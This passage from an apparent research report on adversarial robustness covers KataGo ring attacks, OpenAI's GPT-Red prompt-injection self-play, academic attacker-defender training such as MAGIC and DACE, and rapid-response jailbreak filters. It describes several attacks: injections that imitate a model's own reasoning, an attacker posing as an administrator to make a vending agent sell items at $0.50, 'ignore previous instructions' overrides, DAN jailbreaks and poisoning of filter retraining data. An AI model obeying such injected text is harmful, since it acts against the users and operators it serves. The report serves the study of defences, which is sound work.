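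Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied attempts to remove this weakness. KataGo's developer made the first attempt. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, began from hand-made positions that showed the ring attack. After this training, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then let the attacker practise against the hardened KataGo, and its win rate went from 0% back up to 92% with a slight variation of the same attack. They estimated that training the new attacker took 8% of the computation used for the defence.

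The developer patched KataGo again in February 2024, adding positions from two newer attackers. One attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other's from 91% to 0%. The researchers responded with another attacker, which tended to use bigger and longer rings. It won less often when KataGo searched further ahead, measured in search steps per move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with 64 steps. The new attacker beat the May 2024 version in 75% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps, and in 56% when it used 65,536.

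### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then ran their own, more thorough loop. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's practice games were against the attacker, and the rest were against itself to preserve its ability to play normal Go.

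The final KataGo beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, losing only a few percent of its games when it had enough time to search. Its training data still contained games from every round, which probably helped. Testing it only against these attackers would have made the loop look successful.

The final KataGo faced two new attackers. The first, the ninth in the series, was trained against the final KataGo, which got no further training in response. It won 59% of games at 4,096 search steps and 42% at 65,536. The second started from an early version of the original attacker and never saw the intermediate rounds, much like an outsider who has access only to the released product. It won 81% of games at 512 steps, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo.

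Both new attackers used rings, as did every attacker in the nine rounds, though the rings varied in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. A person would see these as the same trick, so anyone who could avoid one could avoid the others, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one at a time. This is the clearest case of overfitting in any of these studies, because the new attacks were so similar to the old ones and the right response was so simple.

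KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings, which nobody had trained against. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 steps against a version from December 2023 by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

The researchers wondered whether the problem lay in KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board. They trained a Go program with a different type, a transformer, and it lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it. They also cite a study from the same period, in which a hybrid of the two types was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. They suspect the cause is self-play. A program that trains only against itself may never meet an opponent who tries something as odd as the ring.

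### What hardening did to the price of an attack

None of these defences stopped a determined new attacker, but several made attacks harder. MetaSecAlign raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37. Nasr and colleagues wouldn't count this as security, since they think a defence has failed if an attacker can break it with a day's use of ordinary hardware. That standard is sensible for judging whether a defence works in principle. A company that only wants attacks to cost more than they earn might still value the extra 23 queries, especially if it can spot failed attempts and close the attacker's account. The benefit is smaller for prompt injection, because the attacker can practise on their own account before sending anything to a victim.

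In Go, hardening has a larger effect on how much computation an attack takes, but the effect depends on how long KataGo searches. Before the nine rounds, the original attacker won 72% of its games even when KataGo used ten million search steps. Afterwards, the outsider that won 81% at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096, and a second outsider's win rate fell from 91% to 5%. Only the ninth attacker remained dangerous when KataGo searched longer, and it took 26% as much computation to train as the final KataGo, whereas the original attacker took 10% as much as the KataGo it beat. Hardening brought no such gain when KataGo searched little, and the first outsider reached a winning record sooner than the original attacker had.

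The "less than 5%" figure also makes the attack seem less demanding than it was, because it compares the outsider's computation with everything used to train the final KataGo. More than three quarters of that computation had taught KataGo ordinary Go before the experiment began. The outsider used about 21% as much computation as the hardening alone, including the training of all the attackers KataGo faced. Within the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to beat them. Finding a new attack therefore takes most of the computation for defenders as well as attackers.

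Combining defences can make attacks even harder. When Shi and colleagues added the warning to Gemini 2.5, the success rate of the branching search on the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection came from the warning and the training added a little more. However, the warning tells Gemini not to reveal private information, which is a problem for a user who wants it to send their passport number to a travel agent.

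Nasr and colleagues credit a full search for new attacks during training with real robustness to the kinds of attack it covers, but none of the three trained defences they broke used one. The nine rounds in Go came closer to such a search because each attacker learned against the current version of KataGo. The rounds produced a player that beat every attacker it had met.

It is hard to tell which attacks the search has covered. Nine rounds of ring attacks did not cover all ring attacks, though a person would have expected them to. Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection might work, because each known attack took so little compute to defend against. They would need a much greater variety of attackers, and therefore a less compute-intensive way to train them. They also suggest training against a population of opponents instead of one, and using defences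 that continue to update while an attacker is learning.

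## Can attacker and defender learn together without overfitting to each other?

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained against a population of defenders, much as Tseng and colleagues suggested for Go. Unlike the Atlas agent, these defenders learned alongside their attacker, so each side faced an opponent that kept changing. According to *GPT-Red*, the training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest documented safety training run.

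### How GPT-Red trains

1. The training program picks a task, such as summarising film reviews, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the user's login credentials sent to an outside address, and a place to put the attack. The attacker can change only something that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result or a few downloaded files.
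3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and reads what happened. It can revise the draft many times before it submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program puts the final attack in place, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one if it ignored the attack and finished the task.
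7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the checks, the attacker could win every time by rewriting the user's request, and nobody would learn anything about prompt injection. The defender has to finish its task because otherwise it could resist every injection by never opening a web page.

Letting the attacker revise its drafts also helps. OpenAI tested an untrained attacker with the same number of tries, used either as independent attempts or as successive revisions. The revisions succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of tries.

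OpenAI then tested coupling more directly by training a small GPT-5 model separately against three attackers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test and revise its attacks, and one that kept learning (self-play). The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up most robust. OpenAI measured this on held-out attacks, but most of them came from other attackers it had trained in a similar way, which may have favoured the self-play defender.

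GPT-Red's attacks became more elaborate during training. Early attacks told the defender to ignore its previous instructions, while later ones imitated its private reasoning. For example, an attacker might post a film review that ends with what look like the cinema chatbot's own notes, concluding that company policy requires it to recommend the large popcorn. The chatbot may then treat that conclusion as its own.

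GPT-Red also succeeded outside its training tasks. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as an administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order.

### One defender or several

OpenAI's first attempts at self-play used only one defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, a problem called strategy collapse. Once an attack works, training does little to push the attacker toward others until the defender learns to resist it.

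Adding more defenders reduced the problem, especially when they were robust to different kinds of attack. No single trick then beats all of them, so the attacker does better by probing each one for its weakness. To check whether the attacker did this, OpenAI trained one against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks that had beaten each defender against the other eight. Many of the replayed attacks failed, so the attacker had adapted to its targets, but this doesn't by itself show that each defender met a wide variety of attacks.

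Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but worse at beating others. In self-play, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so the attacker seems to have kept its old skills as it gained new ones.

### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Its models since GPT-5.2 had trained on attacks from weaker predecessors of GPT-Red.

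| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, datasets and a whole area of work kept out of training | Mostly GPT-Red | Resisted over 50% in every set, and up to 89% |
| Re-run of a public prompt-injection contest | GPT-Red, which could test its attacks on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Stored attacks from the same contest | People | Resisted all of them |
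| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | An attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each area out of training, along with everything to do with agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. These held-out sets lean towards strong attacks, so a result of 50% doesn't mean that half of all attacks work on GPT-5.6.

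The perfect score on human attacks is limited evidence of robustness because the attacks are a static set that contestants wrote in 2025 for earlier models. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is too large to be chance, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several versions apart and differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red. OpenAI didn't compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

The re-run contest is the most informative test, because the attacker could study GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. The contest also left out the safeguards around the model, so the finished product should be harder to attack. But the defender trained last: GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In Go, KataGo was also the last to train after nine rounds, until Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against it. An equivalent test would train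 a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, preferably an attacker that isn't derived from an OpenAI model.

GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images or span several messages, so the results are mainly evidence about prompt injection in text.

### What game theory promises

Academic groups have run smaller versions of self-play and published more detail about how it fails. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless, and the defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate model judges the result. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless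 request.

The two sides compete over

min over attacker of max over defender of E [ r(prompt, answer) ]

where r is the judge's score, which is negative for an unsafe answer and zero for a plain refusal. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose that some prompt gets an unsafe answer with a score of −0.5. The attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing, which scores 0. So the two sides can't be at an equilibrium while such a prompt exists, and a defender at equilibrium is safe against every prompt.

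Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGIC* that this ensures safety only on average. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Because the defender can always refuse, safety follows almost immediately.

But this conclusion follows because the definition assumes most of what training is meant to achieve. In training, the defender sees only the prompts its attacker writes. The min-max objective for image classifiers has the same gap. "Safe" also means rated safe by the judge. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for a large language model, and their method only approximates one.

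### What happens when one side trains alone

Liu and colleagues also trained a defender alone, on a fixed set of attacks. It quickly became almost perfect at avoiding harmful answers during training, but did less well on attacks from outside its training set. They attribute this to overfitting. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B on two public collections: WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which contains jailbreaks that people have posted online.

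| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak attacks succeed | DAN attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74.2% | 21.7% |
| Defender alone | 51.4% | 12.2% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% |
| Defender alone, plus ordinary conversation | 50.5% | 10.4% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary conversation | 37.2% | 10.6% |

Self-play did much better in the plain comparison, but it also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. The final version of Self-RedTeam therefore mixes in examples of good answers to everyday questions. With those examples, self-play had a smaller lead on WildJailbreak and no lead on DAN. Self-play also processed about 50% more training samples, which may account for some of its lead.

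An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used a single tactic, out of 35 known ones, in 86.3% of its attacks. It kept writing about disinformation campaigns, whatever request it had started from. In self-play, where the attacker and defender train together, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Liu and colleagues calculated that the self-play attacker used the equivalent of 4.6 equally common tactics, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained alone. That is a clear improvement, but still a narrow range of the 35 tactics.

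Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, think it is a mistake. Training the model to attack changes the parameters it needs for defence. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks.

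AdvGame, the method from Paulus and colleagues, uses separate models for the attacker and defender and changes the rewards. In a zero-sum game the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so it can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a proper refusal. AdvGame rewards the attacker only when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Its judge picks the better of two responses, because the researchers consider such comparisons more reliable than scores.

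### A puzzle in MAGIC's results

MAGIC also uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Wen and colleagues first trained the attacker on examples of 20 ways to disguise a request, with the reasoning behind each, and then trained the two models in turns. This reduced the success rate of one set of disguised requests against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3%.

They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The results were odd.

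| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak attacks succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Attacker that never changes | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Learning attacker without the 20 disguises | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The full method resisted fewer attacks than any of the simpler ones, but it answered more of the harmless requests that look like attacks. Wen and colleagues therefore describe it as the best balance. That is a reasonable view, but it doesn't explain why Self-RedTeam's defender became more robust when its attacker could learn, while MAGIC's defender resisted more attacks when its attacker stayed fixed.

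Wen and colleagues also pitted attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved at first, and then further progress became harder. Wen and colleagues interpret this as the game settling into an equilibrium, but it could also mean that the attacker no longer posed much of a threat.

### Two ways for the loop to fail

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to MAGIC and shares six of MAGIC's ten authors. It defines two failures of self-play training and tries to measure them.

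Strategy collapse concerns the attacker. They sort attacks into 120 types by combining 12 kinds of harm with 10 styles, such as slang, role play and emotional manipulation. They then calculate

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 120

where pᵢ is the share of attacks that belong to type i. The result is 1 if the attacker uses all types equally and 0 if it uses only one. The attacker has collapsed if the result falls below a chosen threshold and a few types dominate.

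Suppose 90% of attacks are spread evenly over three types and the other 10% evenly over the remaining 117. With natural logarithms, the three common types contribute 3 × 0.3 × log(1/0.3), or about 1.08. The rare types contribute 0.1 × log(1,170), or about 0.71. The total is 1.79, and dividing it by log 120 (4.79) gives about 0.37.

Adversarial forgetting concerns the defender. Take the attacks that worked at an earlier time t₀ and compare their success rates now, at time t:

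F = average of (success rate at t − success rate at t₀)

The defender has forgotten if F exceeds a small tolerance. This definition misses a lot of forgetting because F compares the current success rate with the rate before the patch. Suppose that the grandmother story gets an ending out of the cinema's chatbot 90% of the time. The developers patch it and the rate drops to 10%, but after further training against crossword clues it rises to 60%. Then F is 0.6 − 0.9, or −0.3, which counts as an improvement even though more than half of the patch's benefit has been lost. Comparing the 60% with the 10% measured just after the patch would give +0.5. A team that wants to detect forgetting therefore has to test each attack right after patching it and keep the result.

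### When the attacker gets worse

Yu and colleagues tested whether MAGIC's attacker was still a threat by trying it on four models that were not used in its training, with 600 harmful requests. They tested their own attacker the same way. The table also shows how the attackers did against the defenders that the two methods produced.

| Attacker | Average on four unseen models | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
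|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC, after 150 steps | 43.9% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| MAGIC, after 300 steps | 14.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| DACE, after 150 steps | 63.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| DACE, after 300 steps | 67.7% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

Between steps 150 and 300, MAGIC's attacker went from better than an untrained model to much worse. Its success rate against MAGIC's defender halved, from 7.7% to 3.8%. A developer who watched only that rate might have credited the defender, but part of the drop came from the attacker getting weaker. The untrained attacker succeeded against MAGIC's defender 10.5% of the time, more often than the attacker trained with that defender.

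This may also explain the puzzle in MAGIC's results. If the learning attacker had become weak by the end of training, the defender could have learned more from a fixed attacker that already had 20 disguises.

Yu and colleagues blame strategy collapse, but their own measure gives only weak support for that. Over the last 15 steps of training, the normalised entropy works out at 0.71 for MAGIC's attacker and 0.72 for DACE's, though MAGIC's attacker used only 55 of the 120 types, compared with 106 for DACE's. A lack of training signal may also have weakened MAGIC's attacker. Both methods use GRPO, an algorithm in which the attacker writes several attacks on the same request and learns from how each did relative to the group's average. If the defender refuses them all, there may be almost no difference between them to learn from.

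DACE's defender has a similar problem with its partner. Yu and colleagues treat the partner's 5.3% success rate as a sign of a strong defence, because the same attacker does so well elsewhere. But the untrained attacker succeeded 10.3% of the time, about as often as it did against MAGIC's defender. DACE's defender seems to have learned much that is specific to its partner's style.

### Rewarding variety and rehearsing old attacks

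DACE adds one remedy for each failure. The attacker has to label each attack it writes with a type, and it earns a bonus for using types that are rare among the successful attacks stored so far. The rarest type earns the full bonus, very common types earn none, and the bonus is halved if the attack fails. An attacker could cheat by giving a false label, but a separate program agreed with about 95% of the labels.

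The defender trains on 64 new attacks and 32 stored ones in each batch. For each stored attack, DACE counts successes, s, and failures, f, and estimates the danger as (1 + s) / (2 + s + f). A newly stored attack has one success, so its estimate is 2/3. One refusal lowers this to 1/2 and a second lowers it to 2/5, at which point DACE discards the attack. The counts also shrink by 10% every round, so older results matter less. DACE selects stored attacks partly at random, favouring those that look dangerous and those with little evidence about them.

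Yu and colleagues removed each remedy in turn. Without the bonus for variety, the stored attacks covered only 35% of the types by the end, with a normalised entropy of 0.52. With the bonus, they covered every type, with an entropy of 0.90. Without rehearsal, 24.5% of the attacks stored around step 100 still worked on the final defender, compared with 12.8% of those stored around step 300, which is consistent with the defender having forgotten the older attacks. With rehearsal, the figures were 7.3% and 8.1%. However, the defender may have rehearsed many of these attacks, so the low rates don't show that it would resist new ones.

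Attacks from outside DACE are a better test. Yu and colleagues ran five automated attack methods against Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge, and DACE's defender did better than MAGIC's against all five. The most successful method was AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies as it runs. Its success rate was 75.0% before training, 54.7% after MAGIC and 42.8% after DACE.

The improvement carries over less well to longer conversations. DACE trains only on single messages. In a test with 158 harmful requests, another program planned ten conversations for each request, and the defender failed if any of them worked. DACE's defender failed on 79.1% of the requests, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC's and 94.9% for the original model. All 120 types describe single messages, so an attacker could cover every type without trying an attack that spans several messages.

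DACE's attacker remained useful against much stronger models. When Yu and colleagues used it to write the attacks for AutoDAN-Turbo, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 was 15.0%, compared with 6.9% when an untrained model wrote them. Against GPT-5.5 the rates were 20.9% and 10.0%.

### The judge as a third player

DACE and MAGIC both used Qwen3Guard as a judge during training, and it also scored their main tests. On WildJailbreak, it measured an attack success rate of 19.8% against MAGIC's defender and 6.8% against DACE's. Yu and colleagues then scored the same defenders with two other judges.

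| Judge | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, used in training | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 25.7% |

DACE leads by 13 points with the first judge, 21 with the second and half a point with the third. Yu and colleagues accept that the lowest rates are an artefact of scoring with the training judge, but point out that DACE still beats MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons scored by the other judges. This is good evidence that DACE is better, though it doesn't establish by how much.

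Before training, the model failed on 25.0% of 320 plain harmful requests according to Qwen3Guard and 25.6% according to GPT-4o. After training with DACE, the rates were 0.9% and 12.2%. This gap could mean that the defender learned to give harmful answers that Qwen3Guard misses. But Self-RedTeam's defender, trained mainly with WildGuard, shows a similar gap (4.7% and 19.4%), so GPT-4o may simply be stricter about answers that partly refuse and partly help.

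### Why a stronger attacker may not be enough

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) also encountered strategy collapse in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which used GRPO to train separate attackers and defenders in turns. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for this purpose, but the Microsoft team got stable results, partly by training the attacker alone first. When both sides started from scratch, the defender dominated because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones.

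The attacker still converged on a few ways of framing a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that encourage more varied wording. One increased the variety of attacks slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the wording varied but left the dominant strategy unchanged, since an attacker can tell the same grandmother story in many different words.

They compared their defenders with those from the earlier methods, using figures that Paulus and colleagues had published for those methods. All the defenders started from Qwen2.5-7B.

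| Method | HarmBench attacks succeed | WildJailbreak attacks succeed | DAN attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| GRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| GRPO, larger attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

The Self-RedTeam row may understate how well the method works, since Liu and colleagues themselves reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2% on DAN for the same model. AdvGame resisted the most attacks, but it also refused more harmless requests than the GRPO defenders.

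Doubling the attacker from 7 to 14 billion parameters improved the defender by about 10 points on WildJailbreak but by less than 2 on DAN. Results on DAN varied by about 6 points between repeated runs, so the larger attacker may have made no difference there. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of attacks in training left the defender vulnerable to DAN, and they propose rewarding the attacker for new strategies instead of new wording.

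DACE gives its attacker a bonus for variety, and with GPT-4o as the judge, its defender let through 8.0% of DAN attacks. MAGIC has no such bonus, yet its defender let through only 8.3%. Both methods train the attacker on many kinds of disguise before self-play begins. When Yu and colleagues removed that training from DACE, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 6.8% to 30.1%, a larger increase than when they removed either the variety bonus or the rehearsal of old attacks. Each figure comes from a single run, but together they suggest that the variety an attacker learns before self-play can matter more than the variety it discovers during it.

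## Can fast patching make up for narrow fixes?

If attackers keep finding ways past hardened models, a developer could try to shorten how long each new attack works. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *Rapid Response*, pointing out that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks in use and blocking the whole class after seeing a handful of examples. Such a fix still has to cover more than the examples that prompted it, but only close relatives of one attack, not everything an attacker might think of.

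### One example of each attack

Peng and colleagues built a test around six published jailbreak strategies, such as escalating gradually over a conversation or encoding the request, and made an altered version of each. For example, the defender saw requests encoded with a simple letter-shifting cipher or numerical character codes, while the altered version used Morse code.

1. The defender sees one successful example of each strategy.
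2. A language model writes about 1,000 more attacks in the style of each example, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The defender uses these attacks, along with harmless questions, to update a defence.
4. The researchers test the defence with fresh attacks from the same strategies and with the altered versions.

The researchers compared five defences. The first retrained the input filter, a small language model that screens prompts before the main model sees them. The second left the filter unchanged but showed it the most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt. The third trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts. The fourth had a language model write pattern-matching rules, and the fifth had one write text to add to each prompt to neutralise the attack.

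Retraining the filter worked best. Averaged over three models, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones, and it hardly increased refusals of harmless questions. The pattern-matching rules also did well on the same strategies, cutting the success rate more than 15-fold. But like the bank's rule that recognised one copy of Mimikatz, they lost much more of their effect on the altered attacks.

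When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of all test attacks succeeded. With 1,000 generated variants per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded.

But Peng and colleagues wrote the altered attacks in advance, and nobody adjusted them to the retrained filter. The 93.6% is therefore good evidence that the fix covers close variants of the example, but only weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who probes the new filter until something works. The MetaSecAlign defence also looked strong until Nasr and colleagues ran a search for attacks tailored to it.

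### A filter that updates within a day

Later studies have looked at filters that keep updating, which are needed because the popular attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to reconstruct which jailbreaks were popular during 2023, and found that different ones dominated at different times. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a fixed filter stopped as few as 12% of attacks of a kind it hadn't been trained on. A filter that flagged unusual inputs and trained on them stopped all such attacks after a median of two updates. *DARWIN* (2026) trains its filter continually against an automated attacker that keeps changing, rather than waiting for real attacks. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine standard test sets.

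The most useful evidence comes from a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor has updated its filter since April 2026. Once staff confirm that a new kind of harmful request is getting through, language models write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones. It then trains a new filter from scratch on the examples from every threat so far. The system releases the new filter if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The second condition directly checks for adversarial forgetting.

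A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. When Sangfor's staff did the work by hand, it took 40 to 90 hours. In about two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training text, and staff had to take over. The models that generate the examples are weak in such languages. The cinema would have the same trouble with its Welsh prompts if the model generating its training examples were weak in Welsh.

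Ming and colleagues scored every version of the filter on six of the threats, which shows how much each patch helped against threats that Sangfor had not yet patched. The score falls when the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. The table leaves out the threat that Sangfor patched first.

| Threat, in order of patching | Original filter | After patches for earlier threats only | After its own patch |
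|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Jailbreaks that use role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Earlier patches raised the filter's score on each threat by 3 to 11 points, and the threat's own patch then raised it by 11 to 74. After five patches, including two against other jailbreak techniques, the filter scored only 68.7 on requests disguised as mathematics. Sangfor's fixes are therefore narrow, in that each does little against the next threat.

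The fixes generalize better within a technique. Ming and colleagues also tested the final filter on attacks reproduced from three academic papers. These attacks used the same general techniques as the training data but were not in it, and the filter scored between 92 and 97. They were also static, so the scores don't measure how long an attacker would need to get past the new filter.

### Retraining from written rules

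*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's filters, which are trained on data that a language model generates from a written list of what to block and allow. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can edit the list, generate new data and retrain the filters. The first system had one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's answers. It increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

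*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that attackers then found. They could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model answer in coded terms that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question, rather than training on examples of both attacks. This removes the blind spot behind the coded answers. It is the kind of fix that McGraw wanted for software, but it was slower than retraining, since the two papers are a year apart.

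Anthropic offered bounties to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious break if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious breaks | Queries by attackers | Added computation, first design = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
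|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheaper classifier screens first | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version uses far less compute because it screens traffic with a very lightweight test of the protected model's own activations and sends only the suspicious traffic, about 5.5%, to a full classifier. The version of the first design in this comparison refused 0.073% of traffic, not 0.38%, so the reduction in refusals is smaller than it first appears.

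The gain in robustness is less certain. Even if the final version were no better than the first, there would be about a 12% chance of attackers finding at most one serious break in 198,000 queries. The combined results for the three newer designs are better evidence of progress, with 8 breaks in 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first, but the questions and bounties also changed over that time.

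Bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. They had found none for the third design either, but experts outside the bounty programme found one for that design, with a lot of effort and automated tools. So a universal jailbreak may exist even if bounty hunters don't find one.

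### How many attacks are open at once

A simple model helps to compare speed with the quality of a fix. Call a class of attack "open" from the day it first works until the day a patch stops it. In the long run,

average number open = arrival rate × average time open

Suppose four new classes of attack appear each month. If each stays open for 3 days, the average number open at any time is 4 × 3/30, or 0.4. If each stays open for 15 days, the average is 2. An attacker needs only one, so the chance that at least one is open also matters. If the classes appear independently and at random, this chance is 1 − e^−0.4, or 33%, for a developer who patches in 3 days and 1 − e^−2, or 86%, for one who takes 15 days.

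Narrow fixes raise the arrival rate, because each variant that gets around a patch counts as a new class. If attackers get around a share *q* of all patches, including patches against earlier variants, the arrival rate becomes 4/(1 − *q*) a month. With *q* at one half, the fast developer faces eight classes a month and has 0.8 open on average. That is still fewer than the slow developer's 2, even if attackers never get around the slow developer's patches. In this model, patching five times as fast makes up for narrow fixes until *q* reaches 80%, when the two averages are equal.

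Sangfor's figures fit the model quite well. Fifteen threats in two months is 7.5 a month. At 20 hours each, about 0.2 would be open at any time on average, not counting the time before someone notices them. Sangfor's staff used to handle at most three or four a month by hand. At that pace, seven to nine of the 15 threats would still have been waiting after two months, and the queue would have kept growing. The formula gives a stable average only if the developer can fix threats as fast as they arrive.

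### Undetected and irreversible attacks

A developer can't start on a patch until it has detected the attack. Suppose detection takes 30 days. Each attack then stays open for 33 days at the fast developer and 45 at the slow one, so the fast developer has 4.4 attacks open on average and the slow one has 6. Most of the advantage of fast patching is gone. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's two kinds of misinformation, its detector never flagged them because the text looked ordinary, so the filter never adapted to them, however quickly it could have retrained.

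The model also counts open attacks equally, regardless of how much harm each one does. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, because the developer can patch the weakness before much harm builds up. It may not be enough where a single answer could do great damage, as with help in making a weapon. Even a much smaller harm can be hard to undo. For example, if an attack has already made OpenAI's browser agent send a user's resignation to the chief executive, patching the agent doesn't retract the message.

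Finally, the arrival rate may depend on the patches. Attackers can learn from each patch, as Beer suggested when explaining Project Zero's variants. They can also attack the update process. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can corrupt the data used to retrain a rapid-response filter. They report that Anthropic uses rapid response in its safeguards. Sangfor still requires a person to confirm each new threat before an update begins, partly to make such corruption harder. This check takes time, so a developer may have to give up some speed to protect the update process.

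### When finding outruns fixing

AI has recently made finding flaws in ordinary software much faster, and the results show what can happen when repairs can't keep up. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to search widely used software for flaws. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

The disclosure dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes gives these figures for 2 November:

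| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
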